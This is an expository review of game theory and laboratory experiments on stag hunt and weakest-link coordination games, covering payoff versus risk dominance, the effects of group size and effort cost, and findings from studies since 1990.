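# Experimental evidence on stag hunt and weakest-link coordination games

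## What are these games, and what does theory predict?

In a stag hunt, everyone does best if all players join a common venture, but a player who joins while others stay out does worse than one who never tried. The name goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), which imagines early humans hunting a deer together. The hunt could succeed only if each man kept to his post, but a man who saw a hare run past would chase it and care little that his companions lost their prey. Economists use the same structure to model team production, markets that are worth visiting only if enough other traders come, and slumps that persist because people expect them to. International relations scholars use it to model the security dilemma between states.

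Since 1990, researchers have had paid volunteers play stag hunts and the closely related weakest-link game in the laboratory. In a weakest-link game, the whole group's result depends on the lowest effort any member chooses. They turned to experiments because the good outcome and the poor one are both stable, so theory cannot predict which one a group will reach, even if the rules and payoffs are known and every player is assumed to be rational.

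### The two-player stag hunt

Suppose two people choose between stag and hare at the same moment, without talking. Stag pays 10 to each if both choose it and 0 to anyone who chooses it alone. Hare pays 8 whatever the other person does.

| Your payoff | Partner chooses stag | Partner chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| You choose stag | 10 | 0 |
| You choose hare | 8 | 8 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has one equilibrium in which both players choose stag and another in which both choose hare. A player who switches alone drops from 10 to 8 in the first and from 8 to 0 in the second. Both equilibria are strict, which means that a player who switches alone always does worse. If the players choose differently, they are not in equilibrium, because either would gain by copying the other.

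Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, which makes it payoff-dominant, or efficient. A pair that settles on hare, or whose choices never match, suffers a coordination failure.

A player's better action depends on what they expect the other player to do. Someone who thinks the partner will choose stag with probability p expects 10p from stag and a certain 8 from hare, so stag is better only if p is above 0.8. The partner's probability of choosing hare must therefore be below 0.2, and this limit is called the basin of attraction of stag. It equals what a player loses by being the only one to leave the stag equilibrium (here 2), divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from being the only one to leave the hare equilibrium (here 8). *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) uses the basin to compare stag hunts with quite different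 payoffs. The first laboratory stag hunt, which Russell Cooper and colleagues reported in 1992, also had a basin of 0.2. The calculation assumes that players care only about their average payoff, and the basin is smaller for a risk-averse player.

Both players know the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them. But neither knows what the other will do. Theorists call this doubt strategic uncertainty, and without it nobody would have a reason to choose hare.

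### The weakest-link game

In a weakest-link game each member of a group picks an effort level, say a whole number from 1 to 7, and earns

payoff = a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (own effort) + c,

where a is larger than b and b is larger than zero. Everyone benefits when the lowest effort rises, everyone pays for their own effort, and any effort above the group's minimum goes to waste. The constant c only keeps payoffs from turning negative.

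The game is in equilibrium whenever everyone chooses the same effort level. Suppose everyone chooses 4. A member who alone goes up to 5 leaves the minimum at 4 and loses b. A member who alone goes down to 3 saves b but lowers the minimum to 3 and so loses a, for a net loss of a − b. Because both moves lower the member's payoff, the equilibrium is strict. The same argument holds at every other level, though at 1 and 7 only one of the two moves is possible. Unequal efforts cannot be an equilibrium, because anyone above the minimum would earn more by lowering their effort to it. Each of the seven equilibria pays everyone a − b more than the one below it.

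Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) reported the first experiment on this game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They set a at $0.20, b at $0.10 and c at $0.60. Each player earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns $0.10.

With only two effort levels, the weakest-link game is a stag hunt for any number of players, as Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. High effort is stag, low effort is hare, and the stag hunt fails if a single hunter is missing. One more step of effort costs *b* and gains *a* only if all the others go at least as high, so it is worth taking when the probability that they all do exceeds *b/a*. At the 1990 payoffs that threshold is one half. How confident a player must be in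 each of the others depends on the size of the group. In a pair, a player need only think the partner more likely than not to choose high effort. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, a player must think each of the other 14 about 95 percent likely to do so.

### Why the usual refinements do not help

Many games have Nash equilibria that look unreasonable, such as ones that rest on a threat nobody would carry out. Theorists developed stricter tests, called refinements, to rule these out. One of the best known, trembling-hand perfection, requires that an equilibrium still hold when there is a small chance that players choose an action by mistake.

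Both equilibria of the stag hunt survive small mistakes. If the partner intends stag but slips one time in a hundred, stag still pays 9.90 on average against 8 for hare. If the partner intends hare and slips as often, stag pays only 0.10 on average. In any strict equilibrium, a player who switches alone does worse, and a small enough chance of error doesn't change that. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, applies the standard equilibrium tests to the weakest-link game and finds that every common effort level passes them all. These tests show whether players would stick to an equilibrium they already expect, but players in a stag hunt do not know which one to expect.

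### Payoff dominance

Choosing among strict equilibria requires a different kind of principle. The obvious candidate is payoff dominance, the principle that rational players will choose an equilibrium if it is better for everybody than all the others. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave it priority in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. Payoff dominance selects stag in the worked example and effort 7 in the weakest-link game, regardless of group size.

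One argument for playing stag draws on Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. The players know they would agree on stag if they could talk, so they can each choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, object that this comes close to assuming that the two players reason as one. In their counterexample, you are offered a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. The best equilibrium is for both of you to accept, but they expect many people would hesitate even after a chance to discuss it.

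A more formal objection is that payoff dominance depends on features of the game that give neither player, acting alone, any reason to choose differently. Suppose each player in the worked example also received a bonus of 5 whenever the *partner* chose hare. Players could not affect their own bonus, so their best reply to any belief about the partner would stay the same. But two hare players would now earn 13 each, against 10 each for two stag players, so payoff dominance would favor hare instead of stag. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, calls Harsanyi and Selten's arguments for ranking payoff dominance first "not fully convincing" and notes that they admitted as much in the postscript to their book.

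### Risk dominance

The rival principle, risk dominance, starts from a player's doubt about what the partner will do. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant action is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to take either action. In the worked example, stag yields 5 on average against such a partner and hare yields 8, so hare is risk-dominant. More generally, stag is risk-dominant when its basin of attraction exceeds one half. The bonus of 5 does not affect risk dominance, which depends only on best replies.

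This idea also comes from Harsanyi and Selten, who ranked it below payoff dominance. Harsanyi later gave up that ranking. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, used those measures to assign each equilibrium a theoretical probability, and took the most probable one as the solution.

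Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, used a small amount of noise about the payoffs to explain why a hunter should treat the partner as equally likely to choose stag or hare. Their argument is easiest to follow if the hare in the worked example is worth an unknown amount x, the same for both hunters, which each hunter estimates with a slight error.

If x is above 10, hare is better whatever the partner does. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 10 knows there is about an even chance that the partner's estimate is higher and that the partner will therefore choose hare. Stag is worth at most about 5 to this hunter and hare about 10, so the hunter chooses hare. The same is true at estimates slightly below 10, which lowers the point above which everyone chooses hare. A hunter at the new point again has about an even chance of having a partner with a higher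 estimate, so the argument repeats until the point reaches 5, where stag and hare are worth the same. Similar reasoning runs upward from zero, below which stag is always better, and shows that hunters choose stag at estimates below 5. Hunters therefore choose hare whenever they estimate its value at more than 5, which is also when hare is risk-dominant. This holds however small the errors are. At a value of 8, both hunters may be nearly certain that stag would be better for the two of them and still choose hare.

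That is a long chain of reasoning to expect of anyone, and van Damme and Carlsson concede that Rousseau assumed his hunters were far less rational. The result also depends on the kind of noise, because noise selects the risk-dominant action only when the hunters are all estimating the same uncertain quantity. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* considers a different case, in which each hunter independently has a small chance of meeting a hare he can't resist. With the payoffs of the worked example, hunting the stag together then remains an equilibrium as long as that chance is at most one in five.

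A second argument for risk dominance assumes hardly any reasoning by the players. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which the more successful strategy spreads but players occasionally switch strategies at random. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players reply to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally make mistakes. If a hundred people meet in pairs to play the worked example and all are used to stag, about 20 have to switch to hare by mistake at the same time before hare becomes the better reply for the rest. If they are all used to hare, about 80 have to switch to stag by mistake before stag becomes the better reply. When mistakes are rare, 80 at once is so much less likely than 20 that the population spends almost all of its time at hare.

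"Almost all of its time" refers to the very long run, however. *Coalitional stochastic stability*, a later paper on such models, reviews two objections. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that a population can take an extremely long time to move from one equilibrium to the other, and James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that, with suitable error rates, any stable state can be the favoured one. A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, so these models offer at best a hint about what will happen in it.

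The various versions of risk dominance agree for two players but differ for larger groups. Suppose a stag hunt pays each of three hunters 10 only if all three take part. The versions differ on how valuable the hare can be before it becomes the recommended choice. From the formulas that van Damme and Carlsson collect, the limit is about 3.8 under Harsanyi and Selten's definition, about 3.3 under the argument from noisy payoffs, and 2.5 under a rule that the game theorists Güth and Kalkofen proposed in 1989. Under another of Güth's rules, it is 5 regardless of the number of hunters. In a weakest-link game with two effort levels, the argument from noise favours high effort only if b/a is below one divided by the number of players. At the 1990 payoffs, b/a exactly equals this limit for two players, so the argument favours low effort in any larger group.

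In the worked example, payoff dominance thus predicts stag, while risk dominance predicts hare. Experimenters have tested the two principles against each other in many such games.

### How experimenters run these games

The subjects are usually students, who earn real money that depends on their own and the other players' choices. Crawford reports that Texas A&M undergraduates in the 1990 weakest-link sessions could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 for about two hours. Some experimenters pay in lottery tickets instead, so that more points mean a better chance at a fixed prize. In theory, this removes any reason to accept fewer points on average in return for less risk. Subjects choose anonymously and, unless the experiment is about communication, can't talk to each other. They typically play the same game for several rounds, from fewer than ten to 75 in the stag hunts that Dal Bó and colleagues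 collected. After each round they get feedback, which in a weakest-link game is often just the lowest effort in the group. This is enough for each player to work out their own payoff.

Experimenters must also decide who plays with whom. Under fixed matching, a subject keeps the same partner or group in every round. Under random matching, subjects play in new pairs or groups each round, and in the strictest version no two subjects meet twice.

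The choice between fixed and random matching affects what a result can show. With a fixed partner, a player has a reason to choose stag that is absent from the single game. A player who chooses stag first loses 8 if the partner chooses hare that round, but if the partner then switches to stag, each later round yields 10 instead of 8, and four such rounds recover the loss. A high rate of stag in fixed pairs may therefore reflect players accepting an early loss to lead their partners to stag, and it is weak evidence of what the same people would do with a stranger. With random matching, most of the benefit of leading a partner to stag goes to other people. Crawford judged that in the 1990 experiment only subjects in fixed pairs seemed to use their choices to influence later ones, while the rest seemed to use past rounds mainly to predict what others would do.

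Random matching does not entirely remove the problem, because in a small room the same two people may meet again. Among the stag hunts with a basin of 0.2 that Dal Bó and colleagues compared, subjects chose stag more often in experiments where any given pair could expect to meet more times. Random matching also reduces independent evidence. Once partners rotate, each person's choices soon affect everyone else's, so a session of twenty subjects is closer to one independent observation than to twenty.

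## Why do large groups sink to the lowest effort while fixed pairs do not?

In the weakest-link game that Van Huyck and colleagues reported in 1990, students earned nearly twice as much per round when everyone chose effort 7 as when everyone chose effort 1. Groups of 14 to 16 still sank to effort 1. When some of these students later played the same game in fixed pairs, nearly all of them reached 7.

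### The 1990 experiment

A student who chose 7 earned $1.30 if everyone else did too but only $0.10 if anyone chose 1, against a certain $0.70 for choosing 1. A session took a roomful of students through as many as four phases, and they learned the rules of each phase only when it began. In phase A the whole room played as one group for ten rounds. In phase B effort was free. Phase A′ brought the cost back. In phase C the students played in pairs at the original payoffs, some with one partner throughout and others with a new partner every round. After each round they normally heard only the lowest effort in their group or pair. Crawford gives the results:

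| Phase | Began at 7 | Began at 1 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: whole group, costly effort | 31% | 2% | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| B: whole group, free effort | 84% | 5% | 96% reached effort 7 by round five |
| A′: whole group, cost restored | 25% | 37% | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| C: new partner every round | 37% | 23% | no clear trend |
| C: same partner throughout | 42% | 26% | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |

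Only two of the 107 students in phase A began at effort 1, the safe choice, while about a third began at 7 and another third at 5. But the few low choices held down everyone's pay, and the other students lowered their effort to match. Across phases A and A′, a group's minimum effort rose only once in 102 rounds, by one step.

Phase B makes it unlikely that the students chose low effort because they misread the payoff table. Effort was free in that phase, so a student who chose 7 could never earn less than by choosing a lower number, whatever the others did. Doubt about the others therefore no longer mattered. Students who had just sunk to effort 1 went almost straight to 7, so they evidently understood that a higher minimum paid everyone more. Once the cost returned, their effort fell again, faster than before.

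Phase B rules out general confusion, but a large group can fail because of one person. In round five of phase B, about 4 percent of the students still chose a number below 7, although they had nothing to gain by it. If such people are assigned to groups at random, nearly half of all groups of 15 will contain at least one.

The pairs in phase C had the same payoffs as the large groups, and their members had already watched two large groups fail. They still began more hopefully than they had in phase A′. A student with a fixed partner can also recover the money lost by trying to lead. Choosing 7 while the partner chooses 1 costs 60 cents compared with choosing 1, and a single later round with both at 7 earns that back. Although the experimenters announce only the minimum, a partner who chose 1 and hears that the minimum was 1 knows that the other person may have gone higher. In a group of 15,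 the same announcement reveals almost nothing about any one person, and a student trying to lead needs 14 other people to raise their choices too.

When partners changed every round, that reason for leading mostly disappeared, and efforts drifted without settling. The comparison is small, with about 30 students in each type of pairing, but the difference suggests that small group size alone did not bring the fixed pairs to an effort of 7.

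### How group size changes the odds

If a player ignores any influence on later rounds and expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 rather than 1 gains 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents otherwise. Choosing 7 therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. If each of the n − 1 others chooses 7 independently with probability p, that chance is p^(n − 1), so p must exceed the (n − 1)th root of one half. A student who is 90 percent sure of each of 14 others should expect all of them to choose 7 only 23 percent of the time.

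The students in the experiment also chose efforts in between, but the same threshold of one half applies to each step up. The last column of this table applies this threshold to the first-round choices in phase A, assuming that each of the other players is a random draw from those 107 students.

| Players in the group | How likely each other player must be to choose 7 rather than 1 | Best effort against the first-round choices in phase A |
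|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 4 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 2 |

With the same mix of fairly ambitious people, the best choice is therefore 5 for someone with one partner and 2 for someone with 14 others. In the actual first round, 93 percent of the students chose more than 2, so most of them had a good reason to choose a lower number even before they heard the minimum.

The calculation depends on the others choosing independently. If everyone reasoned identically, they would all choose the same number, and group size would make no difference. First-round choices ranged from 1 to 7, so the players were far from reasoning identically.

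*Coordination in the Network Minimum Game* (Hoelzemann and Li, 2021) collects average final-round effort from several later experiments with different group sizes. Pairs averaged 6.4 and 6.9 in two experiments, and groups of three averaged 4.1 and 3.5. Groups of six averaged 1.5 and groups of nine averaged 2.1, compared with 1.7 for the 1990 groups of 14 to 16. Most of the drop in effort therefore occurs by the time a group has six members. Longer play does not by itself restore effort, since groups have also failed to coordinate on high effort in experiments with many more rounds and in ones where players could change their effort continuously.

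Di Girolamo and Drouvelis (2015), in *The role of gender composition and size of the group*, found a gentler decline. They had 297 people in Birmingham play ten rounds in fixed groups of three or six, with the 1990 payoff table converted into points. Average effort over all ten rounds was between 5.4 and 5.8 in the groups of three and between 3.5 and 3.8 in the groups of six, depending on whether the groups were all male, all female or mixed. Effort held steady in the smaller groups and fell in the larger ones. Men and women did not differ significantly. Although the mixed groups of six chose effort levels well above 1, they earned about 70 points a round on average, the same as if everyone had chosen 1 from the start.

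Enlarging a group usually increases both the number of players and the number of others each player depends on. Hoelzemann and Li separated the two. In their version of the game, a player's pay depended on their own effort and the lowest effort among the players they were linked to. In one treatment, six players formed a ring in which each depended on one other. Final-round effort averaged 4.9. Rings of three and four players did no better, and the number of players in the ring made no significant difference.

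In another treatment, the six players formed a hierarchy in which each depended on everyone ranked before them. The first player depended on nobody and could safely choose 7, so the second could count on the first, and so could everyone after. Effort averaged 6.7 in the final round. When the researchers added one link, making the first player depend on the last, the average fell to 2.1. Dependence was now circular, so the first player could no longer safely choose 7 and the others had no safe choice to rely on.

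A ring is also a loop, but each player in it needs to trust only one other person, and rings did much better than the dense network with its loop closed. This fits the calculation above, in which the key factor is how many people must all choose high effort. Poor feedback does not explain the failure, because these players saw everyone's effort after every round. Players in a few of the 1990 sessions were also told everyone's effort, with little apparent effect.

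### When the median counts instead of the minimum

In 1991 van Huyck, Battalio and Beil reported a second set of games, in which pay depended on the median effort of a group of nine. In the main version a player earned

$0.10 × (median) − $0.05 × (distance from the median)² + $0.60.

The seven equilibria and their payoffs were the same as in the weakest-link game, with each player earning $1.30 if all nine chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. The effect of one low choice was different, because a single player who drops to 1 while the others stay at 7 does not move the median and so does not reduce the others' earnings.

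In the six groups that began with the main version, the median was 4 or 5 in the first round and stayed there. Crawford reports that, across all versions of the game, the median never changed within any of the 27 series of rounds, which totaled 195 rounds. By the end, nearly everyone was choosing the median their group happened to start with.

A change of rules could still shift them. In another version, players earned nothing unless they matched the median exactly, and four of the six groups jumped from a median of 4 or 5 to 7 when they switched to it. The median never fell when groups switched versions, whatever the order. Crawford suggests that a new game gave everyone a chance to try something better at the same time. The weakest-link groups also had a fresh start when the cost returned after phase B, and nearly everyone had just chosen 7, yet the groups went back down to effort 1.

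### Crawford's explanation

When everyone in a weakest-link group chooses effort 7, each student earns $1.30. If one student drops to 6, that student earns $1.20, which is less than before but more than the $1.10 the others now earn. If people copied whoever earned most, or if better-paid strategies spread as they do in evolution, effort would fall step by step to 1. Crawford shows that 1 is the only effort in the large groups that is stable in this evolutionary sense.

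In his account, though, the students adjust toward whatever effort they expect to pay best, given the last minimum they heard, rather than simply copying the best-paid member. They interpret the same history a little differently, so some expect the next minimum to be higher and others lower. These differences shrink as they gain experience.

In a large weakest-link group, small differences of this kind push the minimum down. It falls if one person becomes slightly more pessimistic than the rest, but rises only if everyone at the bottom moves up and nobody else comes down to replace them. If 14 students are above the minimum and each has a 5 percent chance of dropping below it, the minimum falls in about half of all rounds. With a 10 percent chance, it falls in more than three quarters. In phase A, a group's minimum could still fall after 13 of the rounds, and it fell after nine of them. The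 outcome therefore depends on whether members learn to predict each other faster than the minimum falls. A group that learned quickly enough could in principle settle at 4 or 5, but none of the 1990 groups did.

In the median game, the same differences largely cancel. A few pessimists choosing below the median and a few optimists choosing above it leave it unchanged, and people's expectations eventually converge on that starting point.

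Random pairs fall between large groups and fixed pairs. The student who chose the lower effort in a pair has some reason to raise it, because that choice may have held the pair back, while the student who chose the higher effort has reason to lower it. In the 1990 data, the average rise and fall were almost equal, at 1.1 and 1.0 steps, which would explain why efforts changed without a trend.

Crawford and Bruno Broseta later estimated such models from the experimental data and found that the differences between players started large and declined steadily toward zero. These early differences determined where a group ended up, even though they had disappeared by the end.

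The explanation takes the first-round choices and the amount of disagreement from the data instead of deriving them. Not deriving the first-round choices matters most in the median game, where they settle nearly everything. The explanation also does not cover the fixed pairs, the most successful treatment of 1990, because it assumes that players use the past to predict others, not to influence them. The usual explanation for the pairs is that it is worthwhile to lead a fixed partner to higher effort, but the experiment did not test this directly.

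### The cost of effort

The 1990 comparison between costly and free effort was extreme, and free effort also changes the set of equilibria. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) varied the cost of effort without changing the equilibria. Subjects at the University of Virginia played ten rounds in pairs that were randomly rematched each round. Each chose any effort from 110 to 170 and earned, in pennies, the lower of the two efforts minus a cost *c* times their own. The cost *c* was 1/4 in three sessions of ten people and 3/4 in three others. At either cost, the best reply to a partner whose effort is known is to match that effort, so a theory in which people match what they saw in the last round predicts no difference.

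Average effort began near the middle of the range, around 140, at both costs. By the last three rounds it was 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. Every low-cost session ended with higher average effort than every high-cost session, which would happen by chance one time in twenty. In two further sessions of 20 rounds, effort moved no closer to the extremes after round six or seven, so the pairs' effort had probably more or less settled.

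Goeree and Holt explain the difference by how much each kind of mistake loses. Choosing one unit more effort than the partner loses *c*, the cost of a unit of effort, while choosing one unit less loses 1 − *c*. When *c* is 1/4, aiming too low loses three times as much as aiming too high, so people who are unsure of their partner lean upward. When *c* is 3/4, they lean downward. Goeree and Holt fitted a model in which players make errors, but less often when the errors lose more, with a single parameter for how error-prone people are. The model gave average efforts of 154 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. It fit individual sessions less well. In one high-cost session, players started out pessimistic and effort ended at 112.

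With more players, their theory has the same tipping point as the argument from noisy payoffs, where the number of players times *c* equals one. In the 1990 experiments, this product was exactly one for the pairs and about seven for the large groups. The theory would explain why the large groups fell to the lowest effort while the random pairs showed no clear trend.

The rule also predicts that three players can sustain high effort if its cost is low enough. Marc Knez and Colin Camerer found in 1994 that the biggest loss came when groups grew from two players to three, but they had also set the cost at one half. Goeree and Holt ran one session of three-person groups at that cost, in which effort fell, and another at a cost of one tenth, in which effort rose almost to the maximum. With only one session at each cost, the evidence is suggestive at best.

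Effort was also lower when it cost more in Goeree and Holt's three-person median games, where the average ended at 157 when *c* was 0.1 and at 113 when it was 0.6. The median groups of 1991 may therefore have stayed where they started partly because that game penalized any distance from the median. Goeree and Holt charged only for effort, so a player who expected the other two to agree could save money by choosing the lowest effort.

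Myung and Romero (2013) found that a higher cost of effort lowers average effort but makes players settle sooner. Players keep choosing effort above the group minimum in early rounds when the wasted effort costs them little. A higher cost makes them stop experimenting sooner, and the saving can be large enough to raise average pay.

A higher cost of effort may also reduce how much effort fixed pairs make. In one of Hoelzemann and Li's treatments, ten fixed pairs played the ordinary weakest-link game, but each step of effort cost two thirds of what a step in the minimum was worth, compared with one half in 1990. Their final-round effort averaged 4.5, compared with 6.4 for the 1990 pairs. The two experiments differed in other ways too, including the three phases that the 1990 students had already played, so the higher cost may not be the whole reason.

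## Which payoffs lead pairs to choose stag?

Payoff dominance predicts that pairs will choose stag in every stag hunt, while risk dominance predicts it only when stag's basin of attraction exceeds one half. Experimenters have tested both by varying the payoffs and recording how often subjects choose stag, usually with a new partner each round.

### A dominated action that changes the outcome

In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1990) placed a stag hunt inside larger games that had a third, "cooperative" action. Cooperation was dominated, meaning that another action paid more whatever the partner did, so a player who cares only about their own earnings should never cooperate or expect a partner to. Six of the games contained the same stag hunt, according to *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's (2006) survey of coordination failure in the laboratory.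 In four of those six, two cooperating players would have earned more than in either equilibrium.

The table uses invented payoffs to illustrate how an action that nobody should choose can still matter. It adds such an action, cooperation, to the stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 8 and 0.

| Your payoff | Partner chooses stag | Partner chooses hare | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| You choose stag | 10 | 0 | 0 or 30 |
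| You choose hare | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| You cooperate | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Hare always pays more than cooperating, so the only equilibria in which players don't randomize are still stag with stag and hare with hare. Raising stag's payoff against a cooperator from 0 to 30 doesn't change these equilibria, but it can change which choice pays more on average. If a player thinks the partner has a 20 percent chance of cooperating and a 40 percent chance each of choosing stag or hare, hare pays 9 on average, while the change raises stag's average payoff from 4 to 10.

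The subjects responded to changes of this kind. They rarely cooperated and generally settled on one of the two equilibria, but which one could depend on the payoffs for playing against a cooperator. This contradicts payoff dominance in two ways, because subjects sometimes settled on the worse equilibrium and they reacted to payoffs that don't affect how the two equilibria rank.

An early version of the paper, Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987), explains the result with a modified form of Harsanyi's tracing procedure, in which players start with a rough guess about each other and adjust it until their choices form an equilibrium. If the first guess includes some chance that the partner will cooperate, the payoffs against a cooperative partner can determine which equilibrium the players reach, even if hardly anyone cooperates in the end.

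### How much a wrong choice costs

Goeree and Holt explained effort in pairs by how much a player loses from each kind of mistake. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) had already applied a similar idea to the stag hunt in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*. They compared three games that differ in the optimization premium, which is how much more a player expects to earn from the best reply than from the other action.

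| | Game 2R | Game R | Game 0.6R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose stag | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| You alone choose stag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You alone choose hare | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| Both choose hare | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Stag choices in round 75 | 5% | 25% | 44% |

If the partner chooses stag with probability p, stag in game 2R has an expected payoff of 45p and hare has an expected payoff of 35p + 40(1 − p). Stag's advantage is 50p − 40, or 50(p − 0.8). The same subtraction gives 25(p − 0.8) in game R and 15(p − 0.8) in game 0.6R. In all three games, stag is therefore the better choice only if the partner is more than 80 percent likely to choose it, which makes hare risk-dominant.

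The size of the premium is 50, 25 or 15 times the distance between p and 0.8, depending on the game. A subject who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either action gives up 15 on average by choosing stag in game 2R, but only 4.5 in game 0.6R.

Battalio and his coauthors hypothesized that with a larger premium, subjects would respond more strongly to what earlier partners had done, play would settle sooner, and more groups would end at hare. They recruited 192 subjects and divided them into cohorts of eight, with eight cohorts for each game. Subjects played 75 rounds, each time with a randomly chosen member of their cohort.

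In round 1, 63 percent of all subjects chose stag. By round 75, the share choosing stag differed widely among the three games and was lowest in the game with the largest premium. Devetag and Ortmann report in their survey that the results also supported the other two hypotheses.

Cohorts playing the same game also differed widely. Dal Bó and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and found that, by round 8 of game R, 13 percent of players chose stag in one cohort and 88 percent in another. Hare was the best reply to the first-round choices in all 24 cohorts, so all 24 would have ended at hare if everyone had kept choosing the best reply to what others were doing. Three instead ended with everyone choosing stag.

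Those three cohorts are a problem for the logistic choice model. In that model, as in Goeree and Holt's, players make fewer errors when errors cost more. They are equally likely to choose either action when the expected payoffs are equal, and otherwise favor the action with the higher expected payoff. A player who expects stag less than 80 percent of the time should therefore choose it less than half the time.

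A cohort whose members made many errors could still cross the threshold by luck, but the same errors would keep it from staying at all-stag. Suppose subjects are sensitive enough to payoffs to choose stag 95 percent of the time when everyone else does. They would then choose it only about 8 percent of the time when they expect 63 percent of the others to. A model that explains why the three cohorts stayed at stag therefore does not easily explain how they got there.

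One possible explanation is that some subjects chose stag to influence later rounds. In a cohort of eight, any two subjects would meet about 11 times on average in 75 rounds, so a subject who led others to choose stag had a fair chance of benefiting later.

### The premium or the relative risk?

Across the three games, hare also becomes safer relative to stag as the premium rises. In game 2R hare earns either 35 or 40, so it is nearly safe, while in game 0.6R it earns either 42 or 12. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* (Dubois, Willinger and van Nguyen, 2012) measures this difference with the riskiness ratio, which is hare's payoff range divided by stag's. The ratio is 0.11 in game 2R, 0.44 in game R and 0.67 in game 0.6R.

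To separate the effects of the premium and the riskiness ratio, the researchers ran three games with the same basin (0.2) and the same numbers of subjects, cohorts and rounds as in 2001. When they raised the premium and held the ratio constant, subjects chose stag about as often as before. When they lowered the ratio and held the premium constant, subjects chose stag much less often. A larger premium still made subjects more likely to choose the best reply and more responsive to past play. The results therefore supported the 2001 findings about how subjects learn, but the premium no longer explained how often they chose stag.

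It isn't clear that relative risk is the cause either. With the basin and the premium held constant, making hare relatively safer also reduces what a pair gains by moving from hare to stag. Judging from the payoffs Dal Bó and colleagues list, this gain was about four times as large in the game with the higher riskiness ratio. In the 2001 games, it was 5 in game 2R, 25 in game R and 33 in game 0.6R. Subjects may have chosen hare because it was safe or because stag paid little more, and neither experiment can distinguish these reasons.

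In 2003, David Schmidt and colleagues varied risk dominance and payoff dominance separately. Devetag and Ortmann report that subjects responded to changes in risk dominance but not in payoff dominance. This favors risk as the explanation, although the experiment used an unusual measure of risk dominance.

### The size of the basin

All the games in these two premium experiments had a basin of 0.2. To see how varying the basin affects choices, Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 subjects and 18 treatments. Subjects could not communicate and did not keep the same partner throughout. The researchers rescaled each game so that a pair earned 0 if both chose hare and 1 if both chose stag. They compared choices in round 1 and in round 8, the last round that every experiment reached.

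Subjects chose stag more often when its basin was larger, and the relationship grew stronger with experience. In the two treatments where stag was risk-dominant, 96 and 100 percent of subjects chose it in round 8. Choices varied more across the games where hare was risk-dominant. Nine of the ten subjects chose stag in round 8 of one such game, where stag's basin was one third, but nobody did in two others. Once the researchers controlled for basin size, whether stag was risk-dominant had no significant effect on choices in round 8.

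Most of the 18 treatments had basins between one fifth and one third, which left large gaps in the range of basin sizes. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once, on a single screen, for 15 rounds. Each student had a different partner in every round. In every game, each player earned 90 points if both chose stag and 60 if both chose hare. The games differed in what each player earned when one chose stag and the other chose hare. At the end, the experimenters picked one game from one round at random and paid 35 cents a point for it.

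The table gives the share of students who chose stag in round 15, with the basin in parentheses.

| | Stag alone earns 40 | Stag alone earns 30 | Stag alone earns 20 | Stag alone earns 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare alone earns 85 | 50% (0.20) | 21% (0.14) | 11% (0.11) | 9% (0.09) |
| Hare alone earns 65 | 84% (0.56) | 36% (0.45) | 20% (0.38) | 10% (0.33) |
| Hare alone earns 45 | 96% (0.69) | 80% (0.60) | 40% (0.53) | 19% (0.47) |
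| Hare alone earns 25 | 97% (0.76) | 96% (0.68) | 91% (0.62) | 57% (0.57) |

The students became more sensitive to the payoffs as they played. In round 1, 40 percent chose stag in the game with the smallest basin of attraction for stag, and 84 percent did in the game with the largest. By round 15, those shares were 9 and 97 percent. The size of the basin had little effect on stag choices unless stag was risk-dominant, meaning its basin was larger than one half.

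Risk dominance predicted the majority's choice fairly well here. More than half the students chose stag in seven of the eight games where it was risk-dominant, and in none of the other eight. The exception was the game with a basin of 0.53, where 40 percent chose stag. In the game with a basin of 0.57, stag rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another, so risk dominance is not sufficient for people to settle on stag. It is not necessary either, since several sessions in the pooled data reached 100 percent stag in round 8 although hare was risk-dominant.

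The size of the basin doesn't explain every difference either. Half the students chose stag in the game with a basin of 0.20, compared with 10 percent in the game with a basin of 0.33. The first game's optimization premium is a third of the second's, and hare is much less safe relative to stag in the first game. The results therefore fit both the 2001 account and the one based on relative risk. The gain from moving a pair from hare to stag was 30 in both games, unlike in the earlier ones, so it can't explain the difference.

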